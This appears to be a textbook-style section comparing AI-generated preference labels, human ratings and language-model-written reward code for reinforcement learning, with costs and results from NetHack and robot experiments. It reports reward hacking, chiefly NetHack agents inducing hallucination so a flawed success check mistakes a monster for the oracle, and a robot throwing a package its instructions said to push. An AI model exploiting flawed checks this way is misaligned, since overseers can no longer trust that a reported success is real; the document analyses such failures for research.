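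In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 36% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two requests in a pair. That overstates the inconsistency, because in four of the seven pairs the requests differed enough in meaning that one deserved a higher rating. In the three pairs whose requests meant the same, 17% of ratings still differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

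Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the inconsistency skews ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters rated harm 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

Random answers could produce part of this pattern. If a request deserves a rating of 90 but a fifth of its ratings are random numbers between 0 and 100, the average is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82, so noise alone makes the raters look more lenient. The scale also leaves little room for inconsistency in somebody who rates almost everything near 100. The study has no answer key for checking which group was right, and the team leaves open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

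Noise in ratings can therefore act as a bias, even if no rater is consistently too lenient. Comparisons are less vulnerable, since random choices between two responses only pull the label towards an even split. But people who compare responses also have consistent biases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers and for fluent answers that are wrong. The first is consistent with Lee and colleagues' trial, in which training on human labels lengthened the summaries almost as much as training on AI labels did.

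AI labels are also not reliably consistent. The large PaLM 2 changed its preference on 18% of summary pairs when the summaries swapped order. Tao and Li had GPT-4 label each of 100 pairs ten times, using pairs on which the small labeller and people had disagreed. On average, 66% of its answers for a pair matched its most common answer for that pair, compared with about 62% expected from random choice. The figure was 84% for pairs on which the small labeller and people had agreed.

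People may also be better at recognising when two answers are equally good. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four language models and a group of non-expert annotators compared a trained policy with its starting model. The models' majority verdict was a win for the trained policy in 63.3% of cases, a tie in 23.3% and a loss in 13.3%. The human majority verdict was a win in 50.7% and a loss in 8.7%. Both groups favoured the trained policy in about five out of six cases where they reported a difference, but the models reported differences more often. The test was small, and the paper presents it only as a rough check.

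Bias also depends on whose preferences the labels are meant to match. If the aim is to match the opinion of a particular group, labels from a random sample of that group are unbiased by definition, even if its members like padded answers. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, AI labels don't trace back to any sample of people. They reflect the labeller's training and any principles the developer wrote down. Human labels are unbiased in this sense only if the annotators represent the intended users and understand the question in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Repeating the question won't reveal this difference, because each annotator can answer consistently.

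### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues' estimate for an AI label used GPT-4's prices in September 2023, which were $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. With a prompt of 830 tokens, an explanation of 61 and both orders, the sum is

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

One estimate of the cost of human labels uses the price of Google's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and two summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label would cost $0.67, about twelve times as much as an AI label. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labeller.

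The price gap has since widened. Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an AI label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than $0.01. The next table applies these figures to 100,000 pairs, counting each AI query as $0.01. The audit in the table is the one described earlier, in which two people each label 730 pairs.

| Method | Human label costs $1 | Human label costs $10 |
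|---|---|---|
| One human label per pair | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| AI, one query in each order | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| AI, one query in each order, with audit | $3,460 | $16,600 |
| AI, five queries in each order, with audit | $11,460 | $24,600 |

Even with repeated queries and an audit, AI labels cost about a ninth to a fortieth as much as human labels. At this scale, the audit is worth its cost. But it needs 1,460 human labels regardless of the dataset's size, so below about 1,500 pairs it is cheaper to have people label every pair once.

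Long reasoning raises the price of an AI label. The most accurate of the reasoning judges described earlier generated about 980 tokens before each verdict. An explanation of that length would have raised the cost of each of Lee and colleagues' labels from $0.057 to $0.17. A small labeller like Tao and Li's is almost free to run, but the 6,250 human labels used to train it, at $1 each, cost more than the audit.

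Direct scoring also takes many queries. Lee and colleagues trained their summary policies for eight passes through about 117,000 posts. If direct scoring used the same schedule and one response per post, it needed about 935,000 queries, compared with 184,000 for labelling 92,000 pairs in both orders. The number of queries is one reason they used the smallest PaLM 2 model for direct scoring.

### What developers use

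Developers use different sources of labels. According to Lambert, NVIDIA trains its Nemotron models with a mix of human preference data from Scale AI and feedback from language models. He cites the technical reports on Nemotron Nano 3, Nemotron-Cascade and the Llama-Nemotron reasoning models. Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI to train Claude and has updated the written principles since 2022.

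Many academic papers replace human labels with AI ones and report strong results, while companies often regard their human data as a major technical advantage. Lambert knows of no study of the best balance between human and AI labels across a broad range of tasks. He says nobody has studied whether human data gives developers finer control over how a finished product behaves. He advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human feedback as a project grows.

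Some work sends the difficult cases to people and the rest to a model. People are also still needed for tasks at the limit of what models can do, where no model is a reliable judge. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend treating labels from trained human experts as the gold standard, because a policy can amplify its labeller's biases.

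## AI labels compared with hand-written reward functions

For an agent in a game or a simulator, the usual alternative to AI labels is a hand-written reward function. Good labels outperformed the standard rewards in Lin and colleagues' grid worlds, and even poor labels, used as hints, outperformed a hand-written reward on a button-pressing task. In harder tasks, the hand-written reward may itself be the weak point. Since 2023, designers have also been able to have a language model write the reward function as code.

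### Beating the game score without training on it

NetHack comes with a hand-written reward, its score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches a new dungeon level. Klissarov and colleagues tested whether preference labels from Llama 2 could replace it. They trained agents on the score for a billion steps, saved about ten million observations during training, and had Llama 2 label 500,000 pairs of the game's messages. The reward model's only input was these messages, which appear on just 10–20% of the game's screens.

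Over ten runs, an agent trained only on the reward learned from Llama 2's labels ended with a higher average score than one trained on the game score. Training on the sum of the two rewards worked better still. The agent trained on the score hurried down the stairs, because reaching a new level raises the score immediately, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on Llama 2's labels killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer.

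The score also gives the player points for killing their own pet. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on the labels, though the second figure varied widely between runs.

The labelled messages came from agents that had trained on the score, so the method was not entirely independent of it, but this seems to have mattered little. In a test with the combined reward, performance barely dropped when the team discarded every pair that included a game with a score above 700. It collapsed only when a few tens of thousands of pairs remained. On the easiest task, however, which was reaching the second dungeon level, a standard exploration bonus that needs no labels ended with a higher success rate than the label-based reward.

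### The threshold and the count

Klissarov and colleagues did not use the reward model's scores directly. They normalised the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then set the reward for a message m to

reward(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) is at or above the median score, and 0 otherwise

where N(m) is the number of times the agent has seen that message in the current episode. A message with a score of 1 earns 1 the first time, 0.125 the second time and 0.037 the third. However often the agent repeats it, the total stays below about 1.21. Without the count, a hundred repeats would earn 100.

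Without the count, agents got stuck in endless loops around armour and weapons. Llama 2's labels correctly treated equipment as helpful to a player, but they did not account for the fact that these agents had no action for using it.

The threshold removes noise from the lower half of the scores, but it also removes every penalty. Messages about kicking the player's kitten had some of the lowest scores, but the agent received no penalty for them after the threshold was applied.

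Counting works for short text messages, but two camera images are almost never identical. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, tried to replace the count with a better prompt. They had the labeller compare two sequences of observations instead of two single observations, and instructed it to avoid repetitive sequences. This worked about as well as counting, but only if labelling continued during training and the reward model received earlier observations as input. When they collected all the labels beforehand, performance collapsed.

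### Misalignment by composition

One NetHack task rewards agents for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained with the task reward and Llama 2's reward combined succeeded about 30% of the time, but almost never left the first level.

The agents had learned to wait for a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then kill and eat it. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, so the agents then stayed near a monster without attacking it until it happened to look like the oracle. The program that checks for success tested only whether a nearby character looked like the oracle, so it marked the task complete.

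The team calls this "misalignment by composition", because agents trained on either reward alone behaved acceptably. The name slightly understates the problem with the task reward, whose check was wrong from the start. An agent trained on that reward alone never became good enough to exploit the mistake. Llama 2's reward taught agents to survive for thousands of turns, which made the trick possible. Potential-based shaping would not have ruled out the trick.

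Rewording the prompt changed the agents' behaviour. A second prompt with nearly the same meaning called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty. Agents trained on labels from this prompt went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. The two prompts gave about the same results on the ordinary score task, so testing the rewording only on that task would not have revealed the difference.

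The written check was much easier to repair. The team added the condition that the agent must not be hallucinating. Agents trained with the original prompt still solved the task, though less often.

Researchers can also use prompts to steer an agent deliberately. Telling Llama 2 to prefer combat raised the agent's kills by 150% compared with a prompt that gave no guidance, and telling it to prefer gold raised gold collection by 106%. The combat prompt also raised the reward for attacking the player's dog.

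### Labels, scores, embeddings and code

Preference labels are only one way to get a reward from a language model. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared four:

- preference labels, with a reward model trained on them
- a score from 0 to 5 for each observation, used directly as the reward
- reward code, which the model writes once and the program then runs at every step
- embedding similarity, which turns the observation and the goal description into vectors and rewards the agent for how closely they point in the same direction

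The reward methods were tested on difficult web forms, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm from Meta-World, using Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, for images. Only preference labels produced a useful reward in all four domains. Direct scores did nearly as well on the web forms, where episodes are short, but fell far behind on NetHack. Embedding similarity did worst overall.

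The results for code depended on what the model had to work with. These are the success rates on the robot tasks:

| Reward | Model | Extra help | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that reads images | GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| Code that reads images | GPT-4o | Expert demonstration | 79% |
| Code that reads exact positions | Llama 3 70B | None | 0% |
| Code that reads exact positions | Llama 3 70B | Knowledge of the environment | 10% |
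| Code that reads exact positions | GPT-4o | None | 5% |
| Code that reads exact positions | GPT-4o | Knowledge of the environment | 76% |
| Preference labels on images | PaliGemma | None | 72% |

With standard errors of 6 to 8 points, the three best results are about equal. So in 2024, reward code caught up with labels if a strong model wrote it and a person supplied either a demonstration or an explanation of the environment. PaliGemma needed neither, but it was not reliable on every task. For sweeping a puck into a hole, its labels led to only 15% success until the team fine-tuned it on about 100 images captioned by GPT-4o.

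With that fine-tuning, preference labels averaged 89.9 across the four domains, compared with 86.3 for rewards designed by people. The team does not claim that AI labels are generally better, since an expert can always write what they know into a reward function.

They also tested whether the models understood how these environments work. In one test, a model saw the current observation and an action, and had to pick which of two observations came next. In another, it saw two consecutive observations and had to pick which of two actions connected them. Although the wrong option was random in both tests, the models did poorly. When the models had to write out the next observation in full, they were right 65% of the time on the web forms, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack.

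A labeller can judge that holding a key is better than not holding it, even if it can't predict what a single action will do. That may be why smaller models gave useful labels, while GPT-4o did badly at choosing actions itself in every domain except the web forms. But if the value of a state depends on what the agent can do next, poor knowledge of the environment leads to wrong labels, as it did with the armour that NetHack agents couldn't use.

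### Image labels against the benchmark's own reward

The *RL-VLM-F* experiments compared AI preference labels with hand-written rewards on seven tasks. Some agents trained directly on the benchmark's reward, and others trained on preference labels that a program derived from it. The program's labels should be an upper limit for any labeller trying to match that reward. AI labels did as well as the program's labels or better on every task except folding a cloth. On most tasks, the final policy trained on AI labels was also about as good as one trained directly on the hand-written reward.

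For sweeping a cube into a hole, the AI labels did better than the program's. The hand-written reward includes a term for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for pushing it into a hole. The labeller knew only the goal of bringing the cube closer to the hole, so its labels did not contain that mistake. (This is the team's guess, and they did not test it by removing the term.)

*VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a preference model trained for robot tasks. On a button-pressing task, the model's labels agreed with a script's on 93% of pairs. One learning method reached 90% success with the model's labels and 73% with the script's. Agreement with a hand-written reward is therefore a doubtful measure of a labeller's accuracy, because some of the labeller's apparent errors may result from flaws in the reward.

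These wins also needed some engineering. For its robot tasks, besides hiding the arm, *RL-VLM-F* moved the gripper's starting position close to the object, adjusted the camera, and allowed up to 20,000 queries per task.

### Reward code from recent models

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) compared all of these options in one set-up. The table gives the average success rate on seven Meta-World tasks with rigid objects, and the average cost over those seven plus three tasks with cloth, rope or water. Eureka is a 2023 method in which a language model writes several reward functions, an agent is trained on each, and the model revises the best one. In this comparison, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the code and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the labels.

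| Reward | Success, rigid objects | Labels per rigid task | Model fees | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, dense | 99.3% | 0 | None | 1.0 |
| Success signal only | 69.6% | 0 | None | 1.0 |
| Model-written code (Eureka) | 75.5% | 0 | $0.03 | 1.9 |
| Image labels (*RL-VLM-F*) | 56.8% | 5,000 | $0.79 | 6.7 |
| Ratings (ERL-VLM) | 37.0% | 4,900 | $0.55 | 5.8 |
| Code and video labels (*CoRe*) | 99.0% | 500 | $0.37 | 2.2 |

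The hand-written rewards did best, as expected on a well-known benchmark whose designers had time to tune them. RL-VLM-F had only a quarter of the labels its own team allowed for such tasks, so its result here probably understates how well the method works. ERL-VLM did worse than RL-VLM-F here but better in its own team's tests, so rankings of these methods evidently don't carry over well between set-ups.

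On the cloth, rope and water tasks, however, image labels did better than Eureka's code, presumably because the shape of a cloth is hard to describe with a few variables.

*CoRe* adds the two kinds of reward together. The language model writes four candidate reward functions in each of five rounds. *CoRe* runs each candidate on the clips that the vision-language model has already labelled and keeps the one whose totals agree with the most labels, which avoids training an agent on each candidate. It also uses the labels to train a separate reward model, which covers what the code misses.

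Four rounds of this selection raised average success with the code alone from 53% to 83%. Average success was 59% with the reward model alone and 99% with the sum of the two as the reward. These success rates come from three training runs per task. The labels were mediocre. Given two videos, the vision-language model was right 51.5% of the time, wrong 15% of the time and undecided the rest of the time, so it was right about 77% of the time when it did decide.

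Stronger language models write better reward code. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write rewards for 12 tabletop tasks and four tasks for a simulated humanoid. They recorded how often the robot succeeded and had GPT-4.1 watch videos and rate how well the robot followed the instructions. They converted these ratings to a 0–1 scale.

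| Reward | Tabletop: success / instructions | Humanoid: success / instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, dense | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.08 / 0.25 |
| Eureka with GPT-5 | 0.87 / 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 / 0.47 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.42 / 0.70 |

Here the hand-written rewards did clearly worse, but they were fixed, while GPT-5 could revise its code based on the results. Over five rounds, it tried four candidates per round for the tabletop tasks and eight for the humanoid, or 20 and 40 training runs. A person who could revise a reward 20 times would probably do better than the benchmark's original. On two test tasks, going from one candidate per round to eight raised success from 0.20 to 1.0.

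The humanoid results also show that a robot can succeed at a task without following its instructions. The instructions for one task were to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. The robot trained with Eureka's code threw the package there. Eureka revises its code using only numbers, such as the average of each reward term, and by those numbers the throw was a success. The Reward Design Agent has a vision-language model watch the attempts and describe what went wrong. A language model also rated how well the robots followed instructions, so some of the Reward Design Agent's lead on that measure may reflect preferences that the two models share.

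Other recent systems change how the search for a reward function works or what information it needs. *RF-Agent* (2026) searches a tree of reward functions and reports better results than earlier code-writing methods. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) works from a text description, without the simulator's source code or a human-written measure of success. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes the reward code for a racing game, a vision-language model compares the trained drivers in pairs, and a person comments on the winner before the next round.

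### Finding and repairing a fault

A written rule fails the same way every time, and a reader can often see why. In one round, the Reward Design Agent's humanoid leaned its chest against the package to push it. The visual analysis showed weak contact with the hands. The model then changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the package forward by the smaller of the two hands' contact values, so moving the package earned no reward unless both hands were touching it. Over the rounds, the rating for following instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

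To correct a learned reward, the designer has to find the situations it scores wrongly, collect better labels for them and train it again, because there is no line of code to edit. Klissarov and colleagues noticed the preference for long messages by listing the messages with the highest and lowest scores. Image rewards are harder to list, but one can plot the score over a successful attempt, where it should rise steadily. The *RL-VLM-F* rewards rose overall but with many dips, and for the sweeping task the highest score did not come at the end. Ni and colleagues measured a rank correlation between reward and progress of 0.44 for *RL-VLM-F* and 0.88 for their combination.

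Code is also easier to test before training starts. *Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 write a program to detect each step of a task in an image. A program passed if it detected the step in both expert attempts and in few of 100 random ones. If it failed, GPT-4 had to rewrite it. A designer could run the same test on a learned reward, which should give the expert attempts higher totals. But neither version would catch a thrown package or a hallucinated oracle, because no expert does these things and a random policy almost never does.

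Learned rewards can also fail when the surroundings change. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 vision-language models as reward models for real robots and found that accuracy varied widely between types of robot and between scenes. An 8-billion-parameter model that the team had trained for the purpose was the most accurate overall, ahead of much larger general models. More accurate rewards led to better policies in simulation and on a real robot. Accuracy and policy quality were more closely linked than in the PaLM 2 experiments on summaries, so it is probably worth testing a reward model on the robot and scene where it will be used.

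A hand-written rule avoids this problem in a simulator, where exact positions are available. On a real robot, the rule gets those positions from sensors, so it will be wrong whenever the sensor readings are wrong.

### What each option costs

In Ni and colleagues' comparison, none of the methods cost more than a dollar per task in model fees. Computing time varied more, and *RL-VLM-F* took nearly seven times as long as training on an existing reward function.

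Writing a reward function by hand mainly takes a person's time, which that table does not include. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues describe the work as slow trial and error, but they did not measure how long it takes. AI labels and AI-written code also take people's time. People chose Motif's median threshold and its exponent of 3, and had to assemble GPT-4's programs into a working reward for *Code as Reward*.

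Reward code takes less labelling but more training runs, because each candidate function is tested by training an agent with it. If one run takes an hour on a single machine, 40 candidates take 40 hours. Such a search is rarely practical when the agent learns on a physical robot. *CoRe* avoids most of these runs by choosing between candidates according to how well they agree with a few hundred labels, but this also passes the labeller's consistent mistakes on to the code.

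### A choice for three tasks

Suppose a simulated arm has to push a block onto a mark. The simulator knows the distance d between the block and the mark, so success and progress are both easy to check. A reward of 1 for success, with a potential of 0.9 × (1 − d/50) for distances up to 50 cm, takes two lines of code. At γ = 0.99, moving the block from 20 to 19 cm away earns 0.99 × 0.558 − 0.54, or about 0.012. AI labels would add cost and errors to a task like this. If a task has so many parts that the formula becomes long, a language model can write it, but the designer should read the formula and watch the trained robot before trusting the success rate.

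The next robot has to push a charger into a socket, and a sensor registers when current flows. This signal is correct but sparse. On a similar task in *CoRe*, inserting a peg, agents with only the success signal never succeeded. The designer should keep the signal as the objective and add a potential as a hint. If exact positions are available, model-written code is a better source of hints than image labels. Eureka reached 67% on the peg task, while image labels reached only 15%. If the robot has only a camera, the hints have to come from image labels, and it makes sense to first test the labels on about a hundred images from attempts with a known order. Labels with accuracy near chance, like those for the drawer and door in the shaping experiments, will help little. The designer also has to make sure that the signal is correct, because hints make an agent better at reaching whatever triggers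 the sensor.

No sensor or good formula can measure how neatly a shirt is folded, so labels have to supply the objective. They should preferably be based on short videos, which gave more correct labels than single images in *CoRe*. Anything measurable, such as a limit on force, can still be written in code. Labelling 5,000 pairs in both orders costs about $100, and the audit described earlier costs $1,460 if human labels are $1 each. Without the audit, the designer cannot tell whether the labels agree with human judgements of neatness.
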